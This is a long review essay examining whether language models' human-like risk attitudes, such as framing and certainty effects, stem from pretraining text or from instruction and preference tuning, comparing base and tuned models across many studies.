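Jones and Steinhardt call the model in their disease experiment "davinci-002", but they almost certainly tested text-davinci-002, a tuned model. The base model now named davinci-002, which replaces the original GPT-3 base models according to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, was released in 2023, after the experiment. In 2022 people often dropped the "text-" from the names of the tuned models. For example, Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* uses "davinci-002" for a model that had supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly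 scored outputs. Jones and Steinhardt also ran an experiment on "davinci-001", a name that fits the tuned series too.

It is harder to tell whether Binz and Schulz used base or tuned models. They write only "Davinci" and call the smaller models "Ada", "Babbage" and "Curie". These names fit both the original base models and the tuned series, and OpenAI offered both when Binz and Schulz used its service in 2022.

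The evidence is mixed on whether Binz and Schulz tested a base model or a tuned one. They describe GPT-3 as a model taught only to predict words, which suggests the base model, although writers at the time often described the tuned models in the same way. The answers in the preprint's supplement are tidy, complete sentences, such as "Yes, I think object A is a blicket". A base model can produce such sentences, but it often runs on into another question, so the answers look more like a tuned model's output.

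The moderate probabilities in the gambles fit a base model slightly better. One commenter discussing *An Unexpected GPT-3 Decision in a Simple Gamble*, an informal online test of text-davinci-002, describes that model as often extremely confident for no good reason. But this clue is also weak, because averaging over two orders can make even a very confident model look moderate. It is unclear from the published descriptions which model was used.

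Binz and Schulz's results are direct evidence for the pretraining explanation if they used the original davinci, but if they used text-davinci-002, the biases could also have come from the demonstrations or the ratings.

The labellers for text-davinci-002 rated single outputs for quality instead of comparing two, so their ratings were not preference labels in the strict sense. OpenAI trained the model on outputs that received the top rating, seven out of seven. Labellers who favoured cautious answers could still have made the model more cautious, even though it never went through RLHF.

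So the stronger framing result comes from a model that was almost certainly tuned, and the weaker one from a model that may have been. Both results are compatible with the pretraining explanation, since a tuned model can keep what it learned from text, but neither proves that a base model has human-like risk attitudes.

### Had the models read the answers?

Psychologists have discussed these problems in print for decades, usually alongside the typical human response. A model trained on books and web pages may therefore repeat a published result instead of applying a general attitude to risk. The Linda problem, for example, describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. GPT-3 did too, but Binz himself notes in the Max Planck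 Society's *Artificial Intelligence from a psychologist’s point of view* that it may have learned what people usually reply.

The memory objection offers little support to the preference-label explanation. If a base model repeats the usual answer to the disease problem because the problem appeared in its training text, the answer still came from that text. But the objection does limit the pretraining explanation. Memory of a famous experiment wouldn't make a model cautious about a gamble that nobody has written about, which is the kind of caution a developer would care about.

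Binz and Schulz's results suggest that GPT-3 may have been recalling answers from its training data. In 12 classic problems, including the Linda problem, it always gave either the correct answer or a typical human mistake. But it also gave familiar answers when they altered the problems so that those answers no longer made sense. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. When the puzzle was changed to say that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. In another problem, 85 per cent of a city's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue, so none are black. When asked for the probability that a taxi in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 per cent.

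These failures suggest that GPT-3's answers followed the outline of a familiar problem and didn't account for the changed details. They make memory a plausible explanation for the risk results, but they don't test it directly because none of the altered problems was a choice between gambles.

A program generated the 13,000 gambles, and Binz and Schulz argue that these problems could not have been in the model's training data. If they are right, memorization doesn't explain why Davinci chose between the gambles better than chance. It could still explain the three biases, because those came from the 17 problems based on Kahneman and Tversky's paper. Later researchers used the same dataset of gambles to test how well models predict people's choices, which comes closer to testing human-like risk attitudes on unfamiliar problems.

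One sign that Davinci wasn't simply reciting memorised results is that it did not switch from a sure 3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. That switch is among the best-known results in the field, so a model that had memorised it should have switched as well.

Jones and Steinhardt's results are more mixed. The framing effect appeared for survival probabilities that the original problem never used, so word-for-word recall can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was largest for probabilities below one half, which include the original one third. The log-odds ratio was 2.5 below one half, 1.1 at one half and 1.0 above it. They also kept the story and most of the wording, so the model could have recognised the problem despite the new numbers.

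A better check keeps the structure of the choice and changes the story. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) did this by asking a model called Jev to choose between a certain option and a risky one in the original and edited versions of a framing problem. They collected 250 responses for each combination of version, wording and option order.

Describing the outcomes as losses raised the average probability of the risky option by 34.31 percentage points in the original problem but lowered it by 10.67 points in the edited one. The confidence scores imply that this probability rose from roughly 5 to 40 per cent in the original and fell from roughly 31 to 21 per cent in the edited version. Jev's selected answers alone would not have revealed either effect, because it chose the certain option in all but 15 of the 2,000 responses.

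Jev is not a base model, and it may not be a language model. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) explain in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* that it returns probabilities for a set of permitted answers and never generates text. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, trains it with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions and describes it as "neither small nor an LLM", according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026). The company has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward. We therefore can't use Jev's framing effects to determine whether pretraining text or preference labels produced the biases in GPT-3.

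The experiment is still a reason to be careful about method, because a large, human-like framing effect on a classic problem reversed when the researchers edited the problem. The model may have memorized the classic problem, or the edited story may have differed in some way that made risk less attractive when the outcomes were losses.

One edited story is also a very small sample. Imperatrice and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a version of the Linda problem, where Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original and wrong in all 500 to the edited version. When they wrote 30 more scenarios, Jev was always right in 11, always wrong in nine, and inconsistent in ten. The framing effect could vary just as much between stories, but they did not run a similar follow-up for it.

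## Language models as simulated economic agents

Economists also use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. They give a model a situation and a set of preferences, then observe its choices. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, calls this stand-in *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory.

Horton calls supplying these details "endowing" the model. An endowment is a sentence or two in the prompt that gives the model money, information, a political outlook or a wish to be fair. Horton compares it to the card showing a participant in a laboratory market what her goods cost to make. One model can play many people this way, and all the experiments in the 2023 paper cost about $50. The main purpose is to try out a study cheaply before running it with people. The method depends on a claim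 about why models behave like people, and that claim overlaps with the pretraining explanation.

### Horton's four experiments

In the first experiment, GPT-3 divided money between itself and another player. In one choice, it could give both players 400, or keep 400 and give the other player 750. In the original study, 31 per cent of people chose the equal split. Without instructions about what to value, text-davinci-003 chose the larger total. It switched to equal splits when Horton told it to care only about equality, and to its own highest payoff when he told it to be selfish. The smaller models text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 mostly made the same choice whatever their instructions.

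In the second experiment, agents judged whether it was unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Agents with right-wing views objected less, though even the libertarian agents disapproved of the largest increases. The wording of the price change made little difference. In the fourth experiment, the model hired a dishwasher from applicants with different experience and wage demands. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the hired worker's pay by $1.83 and experience by about two months. Horton's field experiment with real employers found effects in the same direction.

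Of Horton's experiments, the third comes closest to testing risk attitudes. Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people are more likely to choose an option when it is presented as the status quo. In one of their problems, people had to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. Horton gave his agents different views about whether car or highway safety mattered more, then presented each possible division in turn as the current one. He reports that text-davinci-003 favoured the current division.

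A later version of the paper, which Horton wrote with co-authors, repeats this test on five newer models. They created 24 agents by combining 12 opinions about safety with owning or not owning a car, and collected 6,999 choices among four budgets. They then estimated how much the status quo label raised the log-odds of choosing a budget:

| Model | Increase in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
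| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 1.4 |

Economists often attribute status quo bias to loss aversion, but the bias is weak evidence of it. Moving money from highways to cars is a loss for one programme and a gain for the other, so the budget stays the same if the loss counts for more. It may also stay the same because the current division looks like the considered judgement of whoever set it, or because an assistant trained to be careful avoids recommending change.

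The study provides no evidence about base models. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 with RLHF, the smaller models have names from OpenAI's tuned series, and the five newer models are finished assistants.

### Does human text make a model an implicit person?

Horton gives two reasons for treating language models as "implicit computational models of humans". Developers design the models to respond as a person would, and the training text contains many examples of people reasoning about what to buy, how to bargain and whether to accept a job. Only the second reason is specific to pretraining, since the first could equally describe tuning on answers that contractors write and rank.

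The 2023 paper mentions RLHF as something a researcher might add, for instance to create an agent with a trader's experience, although the paper's main model had already been trained with it. The later version includes tuning in its account of why simulations work, but still interprets the status quo results as a human habit that remains even after substantial tuning. Knowing that the habit remained would have required first finding it in the base models.

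Horton also considers whether GPT-3 was reciting published results. He asked text-davinci-003 what share of people had chosen the first option in four of the money-division problems. It answered 59, 57, 43 and 16 per cent; the correct figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. So the model had not memorised the numbers, or at least couldn't retrieve them when asked. It could still have learned the general finding, which for status quo bias is enough to produce the right answer.

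The later version includes a more interesting test that does involve risk. The economist Ryan Oprea asked whether the "fourfold pattern", in which people's attitudes to gains and losses reverse when the outcomes become unlikely, also occurs without risk. His participants valued sets of 100 boxes, some of which contained money. In one condition they received the contents of a randomly chosen box. In the other they received the average of all the boxes, so the payment was certain and anyone could calculate it. The pattern appeared in both conditions. Oprea concluded that it comes from the difficulty of the problem, but his critics reply that people misread the second condition as another lottery.

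Horton and his co-authors gave a version of this task to five models, with amounts of $50 and 19 different probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku showed the fourfold pattern clearly, both with and without risk. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the expected value, but showed the human pattern when the prompt described them as "very bad at math". The researchers found no published relationship between mathematical ability and these errors that the models could have copied, so they think the models learned the relationship from many examples of people making decisions.

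This is probably the best argument for the pretraining explanation in the research on simulated agents. A few labellers ranking chatbot answers seem an unlikely source for such a specific link. But all five models were tuned, and tuning had taught them to play the roles they were given. The test suggests that the models had learned how people who are bad at arithmetic value gambles, though three of the five did not value gambles this way by default. The results without risk also raise a problem for tests of base models, because a base model that overvalues a 10 per cent chance of $50 may simply be bad at multiplying and have no attitude to risk.

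### Which models pass the entry test

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, started from the same idea about text and asked how far models share any human biases embedded in the text they are trained on. They had nine models play games from experimental economics and fitted the utility functions that economists use for people. For risk, they estimated certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a chooser finds exactly as good as a gamble. For example, someone who gives up an even chance of winning $100 once the sure amount on offer reaches $40 has a certainty equivalent of $40. The gamble's expected value is $50, and the $10 difference is the risk premium, which is positive for a risk-averse chooser.

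*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies this method to newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. It adjusts each risk premium for the spread of the gamble so that bets with different stakes can be compared.

Ross and colleagues used 56 gambles and asked each question 100 times. Before fitting anything, they checked that a model switched consistently between the gamble and the sure amount. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Neither distorted the probabilities of gains, and both were less loss-averse than people. In the detailed results, both were also less risk-averse than people for gains, although they describe the models' risk aversion as similar to people's in the introduction. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people do, while GPT-4 avoided it.

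Both models were preference-tuned, so these results can't show what pretraining contributed. The check is sensible, but it tends to remove the models that would be most informative about the origin of a bias. Base models are bad at answering in a required format, so they are likely to fail it. Ross and colleagues list three Llama 2 models without saying whether they were base or chat versions. If any were base models, the check excluded them before their risk attitudes were measured.

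Their attempts to give GPT-4 a risk attitude had mixed results. Telling it to be risk-averse or risk-seeking did not reliably change its choices, and sometimes had unexpected effects for losses. A single worked example did change its choices, but when given one example for gains and another for losses, GPT-4 confused the two. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that prompting a model to be more risk-averse also activates unrelated concepts in its network, which is a reason for caution about such prompts. When a model chose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index and US Treasuries, directly adjusting its internal representation of risk aversion changed its choices more smoothly than rewording the prompt did.

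### Why larger models might look more human

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. From each family they took an older model and two versions of a more advanced one, one large and one small. They asked six questions about preferences, including the pair about $1,000 and $2,000 that Binz and Schulz used to test framing, and ten about beliefs, such as judgements of probability. They classed each answer as rational, human-like but irrational, or neither.

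On the preference questions, the larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On the belief questions, the larger and more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Asking a model to think like a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational on both kinds of question.

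Bini and colleagues conjecture that the trend in preferences is partly due to RLHF, because advanced models rely on it more. That would favour the preference-label explanation, but they did not test the conjecture. The pretraining explanation predicts the same trend, because a larger model trained on more text should more accurately reproduce the patterns in that text, including how people choose. Some of the increase could also come from better comprehension, if the weaker models more often gave answers that were neither rational nor human-like.

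The trend may not be general. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku differ by a single question, and in the box experiment the more capable models moved away from the human pattern and towards expected value. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to argue that more human feedback always makes a model's risk preferences more human.

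In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write that developers instil some of models' tendencies deliberately, by rewarding caution or politeness through RLHF or DPO, while others emerge unintentionally from the pretraining text. This seems reasonable, but it is a premise of their study, not a result.

Cook and colleagues tested ten open models, including Gemma 3 27B, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 13B, on dividing money and on a simulated job search. Most models split the money about evenly, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than is usual in people. When the prompt presented the same problem as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. The researchers suspect that tuning teaches models to give answers that look fair. In the job search, a model either accepted a wage offer or waited for another, and the researchers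 used these choices to estimate its patience. The choices were less consistent than those in the money task.

Neither task measures risk aversion as directly as a choice between gambles. Cook and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour only after training, through prompts and adjustments to their internal activity. To tell how much of a tendency came from the training text and how much from feedback, they would have had to compare versions of a model from before and after the feedback. OLMo 2's public checkpoints make this comparison possible.

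The same problem affects negative results. GPT-4's weak loss aversion could come from its pretraining text or from later training. The source matters little to an economist who only wants a cheap preview of an experiment, since the simulation can be useful either way.

### An investment task with a so-called base model

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, appear to compare a base model with tuned copies of it, which the other studies do not do. They asked models how much of $10 they would put into an asset with equal chances of doubling the investment or losing all of it. A version of Mistral that they call the base model invested $6.98 on average. They then trained copies of it on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The copy trained only on harmless answers invested exactly $5 every time. The copy trained on all three kinds invested $1.82 and described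 itself as risk-averse about 98 per cent of the time.

But the starting model was almost certainly not a base model. Its full name is "mistral-ft-optimized-1227", where "ft" presumably stands for fine-tuned, and a footnote distinguishes it from the original Mistral 7B v0.1. When the starting model was asked directly about its attitude to risk, its most common answer was risk-neutral according to the paper's introduction, but risk-loving according to the results section.

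The investment task is hard to interpret too. Every investment leaves an expected total of $10, so a risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer any amount. Strictly, a risk-averse investor should invest nothing and a risk-seeking one everything. An average of $6.98 could come from a mild taste for risk or from answers scattered over the whole range, and $5 may just reflect a habit of splitting things in half.

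The change after training is more informative than the starting point. The combined dataset had only about 180 examples, a quarter of which the researchers held back for validation. Only the harmlessness examples concerned risk, yet the models trained on helpfulness or honesty also invested less than the starting model. A small amount of later training can evidently make a model much more cautious about money. The paper describes no reward model for this step, so the training seems to have been ordinary fine-tuning on approved answers. If so, the experiment shows more about the influence of example answers than about the influence of preference labels.

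The combined model was also cautious in a more realistic choice between an S&P 500 fund and ten-year Treasury notes. With returns from recessions, it put 4 per cent into the fund, compared with the starting model's 43 per cent. Instructions to be risk-loving did not remove the gap.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng also ran the $10 task on 30 models, nearly all of them chat models. Average investments ranged from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B Chat to the full $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b. Models that more often refused to state a risk preference tended to invest less. According to the fitted relationship, a model that refused all 180 times would invest about $2.18 less than one that never refused, even if the two were equally likely to be classed as risk-loving. Models mostly learn to refuse during tuning, so their caution may come from tuning as well. However, the models compared are unrelated and differ in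 much more than how often they refuse.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) also uses the word "base" ambiguously. It refers to an OLMo model before training on risk preferences, but that model may already have had ordinary tuning. The model's loss-aversion multiplier was about 1.03 before this training and 0.98 after, compared with 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's students. However, the model was playing someone who seeks risk with both gains and losses, so the low values describe that role.

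Wang and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on investment questions, including comparisons of the risk in different portfolios. They used a chat format for the tuned models and separate prompts for the base models, so part of any difference between base and tuned models could come from the prompts.

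## How well base models predict the gambles people choose

Researchers can also test how well a base model predicts people's choices. They present a choice that someone has already faced and measure the probability the model assigns to the option that person picked. They can do this with thousands of unfamiliar gambles instead of a few famous ones.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Researchers average it over the choices, and lower is better. Random guessing between two options gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69, whatever people choose. If a model gives the sure amount a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.22 when the person takes the sure amount and 1.61 when the person gambles.

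Suppose seven in ten people take the sure amount. A model that gives it a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 ≈ 0.61 on average. No model can do better unless it can tell the ten people apart, so even an excellent model may score only a little below 0.69, the score for a 50-50 guess. A model that gives the sure amount a probability of 0.95 scores 0.93, which is worse than guessing, although it leans the same way as most people. A bad score can therefore result from overconfidence rather than the wrong preference.

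### LLaMA before and after fitting

In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) ran this test on LLaMA 65B, a true base model released in early 2023, before chatbot output had spread widely on the web. They took the gambles from the 13,000-gamble dataset they had already used with GPT-3. Each prompt described two machines that paid out dollars with stated probabilities, and it ended just before the number of the chosen machine.

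They used LLaMA in two ways. First, they read off its probabilities for the two machines. Then they fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from the activations of LLaMA's final layer, the numbers from which the network calculates its next-token probabilities. They did not change the network itself, and they scored the regression only on data left out of the fitting.

Unfitted LLaMA scored 96,248.5 on the gambles (lower is better), which Binz and Schulz describe as close to chance. The fitted version scored 48,002.3, slightly better than the 49,448.1 of BEAST, a psychological model designed for choices like these. These scores are totals over the dataset.

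In another task, people chose between a described gamble and a machine whose past payouts they had seen. Binz and Schulz used this task to choose two settings but not to fit the regression. Guessing scored 5,977.7 in total (lower is better), which implies about 8,600 choices at 0.69 each. Dividing each total by 8,600 gives about 0.73 per choice for unfitted LLaMA, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.52 for the fitted version. People relied mostly on the described gamble and neglected the payouts they had seen. The fitted version showed the same bias, while unfitted LLaMA gave the two equal weight.

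Overconfidence is unlikely to be the main reason for LLaMA's poor scores, because Binz and Schulz fitted a temperature to the human choices even for the unfitted model, which softens probabilities that are too extreme. LLaMA may still have strongly favoured one machine because of its number, as they don't report swapping the machines to rule this out. The prompt also stated that the goal was to maximise dollars, which might have favoured an expected-value answer over a typical human one. But LLaMA did poorly at maximising dollars too, with an average regret of 1.85, compared with 1.24 for people and 1.35 for the fitted version.

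These results are evidence against the idea that LLaMA 65B already had a human-like risk attitude, at least with this prompt. If the model had learned people's habits from its training text and applied them to new gambles, it should have predicted people's choices clearly better than chance.

### Centaur and its Llama base model

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, calling the result Centaur. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only small components added throughout the network, amounting to 0.15 per cent of its size. They then tested how wellCentaur and the original Llama predicted the choices of participants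 whose data they had not used in training.

The starting model was almost certainly a base model. Binz and colleagues describe it as pretrained and compare it separately with versions that other developers had tuned.

An example transcript offers 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 points, which is Kahneman and Tversky's problem on a smaller scale. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), gives average scores per choice for several tasks involving risk:

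| Task | Llama before fitting | Centaur | Fitted prospect-theory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13,000-gamble dataset | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.656 |
| CPC18, from a 2018 prediction competition | 0.412 | 0.339 | 0.661 |
| Decisions from description | 0.757 | 0.534 | 0.612 |
| Risky choice | 0.648 | 0.428 | None |

Before any fitting, Llama predicted choices better than random guessing between two options, which scores 0.69, in three of the four tasks. In the first two, it also beat a prospect-theory model whose parameters the researchers had fitted to other participants. These results at first appear to be strong evidence for the pretraining explanation and to contradict the result for LLaMA 65B.

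However, the 2023 study prompted the model with each gamble by itself, while the Centaur transcripts also included everything the participant had done earlier in the session. Someone who has just gambled several times will probably gamble again, and a model can continue that pattern without having any attitude to risk of its own.

A further analysis suggests that this history matters a great deal. For the 13,000-gamble dataset, Binz and colleagues estimated a ceiling on how accurately each choice could be predicted on its own. Centaur exceeded this ceiling, which they attribute to its use of the earlier choices. When they made it predict each choice independently, it did only about as well as the prospect-theory model and reached roughly half the ceiling. Since Centaur lost its lead without the history, unfitted Llama's lead over prospect theory probably depended on the history too.

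The prospect-theory model was also a weak baseline. It used the same parameters for everybody, took no account of what a participant had just done, and replaced the curved decision weights of the 1992 theory with a straight line. On the two large datasets, it scored only slightly better than guessing.

In "decisions from description", people choose between gambles with stated amounts and probabilities, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. Unfitted Llama predicted these choices worse than guessing would, with a score of 0.757. Overconfidence could explain some of this, but the result is hard to reconcile with the model having a strong human-like attitude to described gambles before fitting. Its better scores on the other tasks are unlikely to come from memorised transcripts, because Binz and colleagues checked the experiments for signs of memorisation and found none.

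They also scored three Llama models that other developers had tuned for purposes such as following instructions, reasoning and role-play. None of them predicted human choices better than the base model over the whole collection. This is only weak evidence against the preference-label explanation. If ordinary tuning made models choose like people, at least one of the three should have improved, but most of the collection doesn't involve gambles, and the score penalizes the overconfidence that tuning often produces.

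### What fitting reveals about the base model

The improvement after fitting shows that the base model contained useful information about the gambles. The 2023 experiment shows this more clearly, because the regression could use only what was already in LLaMA's final layer. But a model can contain useful information about a gamble without having a human attitude towards it.

If LLaMA's activations encode the amounts and probabilities in a form that a regression can easily combine, the regression could learn from the human choices that a loss of $10 matters more than a gain of $10. The loss aversion would then come from those choices, and LLaMA would contribute only a convenient encoding of the gambles. A network trained only on arithmetic might provide one too.

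One way to separate these contributions would be to fit the same regression to the choices of two artificial choosers, one that always maximises expected value and one that seeks risk. If the regression learned these choices as quickly as human ones, the activations would describe gambles well but would not make human choices especially easy to learn. If it needed far fewer examples to learn the human choices, the pretraining text would have shaped the activations in a way that made those choices easier to learn.

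Centaur is harder to interpret because its added components change the network's internal calculations. Its own risk-taking was closer to people's than unfitted Llama's was on *CogBench*, a set of psychological tests for language models, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). This suggests, if anything, that the fitting added some of the human-like behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions more broadly whether success at predicting people shows that a model's inner workings resemble human thinking.

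### Strategic games and simple lotteries

A cleaner comparison involves no fitting. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families. They call the tuned models "aligned", which usually means that developers used both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Some of the base models are also not purely base models, including the two from the OLMo 3 family, whose midtraining contained instructions.

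Each prompt ended with the beginning of a data record, so that the next word should be the decision. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair if either model gave less than 80 per cent of its probability to the valid answers. They also dropped pairs in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. In each remaining pair, the winner was the model whose probabilities had the higher correlation with what people did:

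| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games over several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the longer games, people divided money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with another player. Base models predicted people's choices better than tuned models in all of these games. They still won about five comparisons for every one they lost when both versions received the same plain text, so the chat format does not explain the tuned models' worse predictions.

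The base models' advantage appears only once the players have a history. In the first round of bargaining, the tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning pushes a model towards behaviour that people approve of, while real players also bluff and retaliate. Base models may simply be better at continuing the pattern of a particular game, as unfitted Llama could continue a participant's earlier choices in the Centaur transcripts.

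For games played once, Shapira and colleagues offer more direct evidence that tuning moves predictions towards textbook answers. The tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This result needs some caution because the paper's detailed results list near-zero correlations with human choices for these games, which does not fit its rule of excluding pairs where both models score below 0.3.

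The base models lost on the lotteries, the part of the study that bears directly on risk attitudes. The dataset has 1,001 problems, each answered by 28 to 31 people. A typical problem offers a choice between a 60 per cent chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80 per cent chance of $7 (otherwise $1). There is no opponent and no history to continue. The 213 wins come from elsewhere in the study, so they don't show that base models are better at predicting human choices under risk.

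The total of 62 to 28 hides large differences between model families. These are some of the correlations with the share of people choosing each lottery:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.74 |

Before any exclusions, the base model did better in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs, and three more were tied to two decimal places. Qwen models account for most of the base models' wins, while in the other families the tuned version usually won. The 90 comparisons are not fully independent, because some models appear in more than one pair.

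It is unclear why Qwen differs. If its pretraining text already contained a lot of instruction data, tuning would have added less. The small gaps for both OLMo 3 pairs (0.46 against 0.50, and 0.65 against 0.68) fit this explanation, but OLMo 2 13B has a similar gap.

Qwen2 72B's correlation of 0.81 shows that a model can make good predictions about lotteries without tuning. It also suggests that LLaMA 65B performed near chance partly because it was an early model, although the two studies used different scores and prompts.

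However, a high correlation does not establish a human-like risk attitude, because correlation ignores whether a model favours the riskier option more than people do overall. Suppose that 20, 40 and 60 per cent of people choose the riskier option in three problems, and a model gives it probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, even though the model's probabilities are 0.3 too high in every problem. Its average negative log-likelihood would be 0.85, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option a probability of 0.5.

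For the same reason, the tuned models' 62 wins are not good evidence for the preference-label explanation. Tuning may have made the models cautious in the way people are, but it may also have made them better at reading the problem or calculating expected values. If people usually choose the lottery with the higher expected value, a model that only compared expected values would score well. The informative problems are those in which most people choose the lottery with the lower expected value, because such a model would get them wrong.

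## The certainty effect before and after instruction tuning

The lottery comparison could not separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak and colleagues tested for the certainty effect in four tuned models, two of which had no preference tuning, and in their base versions. They concluded that tuned models are more biased than their base models. This seems to weaken the pretraining explanation, but one of their follow-up checks supports it.

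### From two prompts to a bias score

The prompts follow a problem from Kahneman and Tversky. The treatment version offers a choice between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The control version divides both probabilities by four, to 20 and 25 per cent.

Itzhak and colleagues wrote three templates, varied the prizes between $2,400 and $5,000, stated the chances as probabilities or percentages, and used every order of the options. This produced 504 treatment prompts and 336 control prompts. They kept the numbers close to those in the original research, and they acknowledge that these well-known problems may have appeared in the models' training data.

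In each prompt, the "target" is the option that is certain in the treatment version, or its counterpart in the control version. The bias score is:

share of treatment prompts where the model picks the target − share of control prompts where it picks the target

The tuned models simply wrote their choice, such as "Option 1". The base models tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. They adjusted each answer's probability after the full prompt by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which corrects for a general preference for one label. With invented numbers, the calculation for one pair of prompts looks like this:

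| Prompt | Option | Probability after the prompt | Probability after "Answer:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A: 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Control | B: 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Treatment | A: 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Treatment | B: $3,000 for certain | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.8 |

The model picks the option with the higher ratio, which is A in the control version and B in the treatment version. B is the target, so the pair scores 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible shift in the human direction. Without the correction, the model would have picked B both times and the score would have been 0.

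A model that picked the target in 378 of the 504 treatment prompts (75 per cent) and 168 of the 336 control prompts (50 per cent) would score 0.25 over the whole dataset. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents would score 0.45 (0.80 − 0.35) on the original problem.

The score can be zero even when the target's probability changes, because it counts only which answer is most probable. If that probability rises from 0.30 in the control version to 0.45 in the treatment version, another answer is still more probable in both, so the change doesn't affect the score. The log-odds ratio for that change is 0.65, about the same as the average certainty effect in Binz and Schulz's GPT-3 experiment.

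### Pairs with and without preference tuning

These are the scores for the certainty effect:

| Base model | Score | Tuned model | Later training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 0.09 | Flan-T5 | Instructions only | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions only | 0.29 |
| davinci | 0.00 | text-davinci-002 | Demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 0.24 |
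| davinci | 0.00 | text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 0.67 |

Davinci and Mistral 7B are ordinary base models. T5 differs slightly because it learned to fill in missing stretches of text rather than continue it. The version tested here, 1.1, had no labelled tasks in its pretraining, unlike the original T5.

All four tuned models scored significantly above zero, as did T5 before tuning, although its score was small. The increase from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant, so Mistral is the only pair of base and tuned models differing by instruction tuning alone that shows a clear increase. The significant results need some caution because all 840 prompts come from three templates, so they are not independent tests.

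The two instruction-only pairs also differ in how much we know about their training. Flan-T5 was tuned on Flan, a dataset of more than 1,000 language tasks. The developers of Mistral Instruct used public instruction datasets that Itzhak and colleagues could not identify, and some of the answers in them may have come from a preference-tuned chatbot. The evidence that the certainty effect rose is weaker for the Flan-T5 pair, whose training is better documented.

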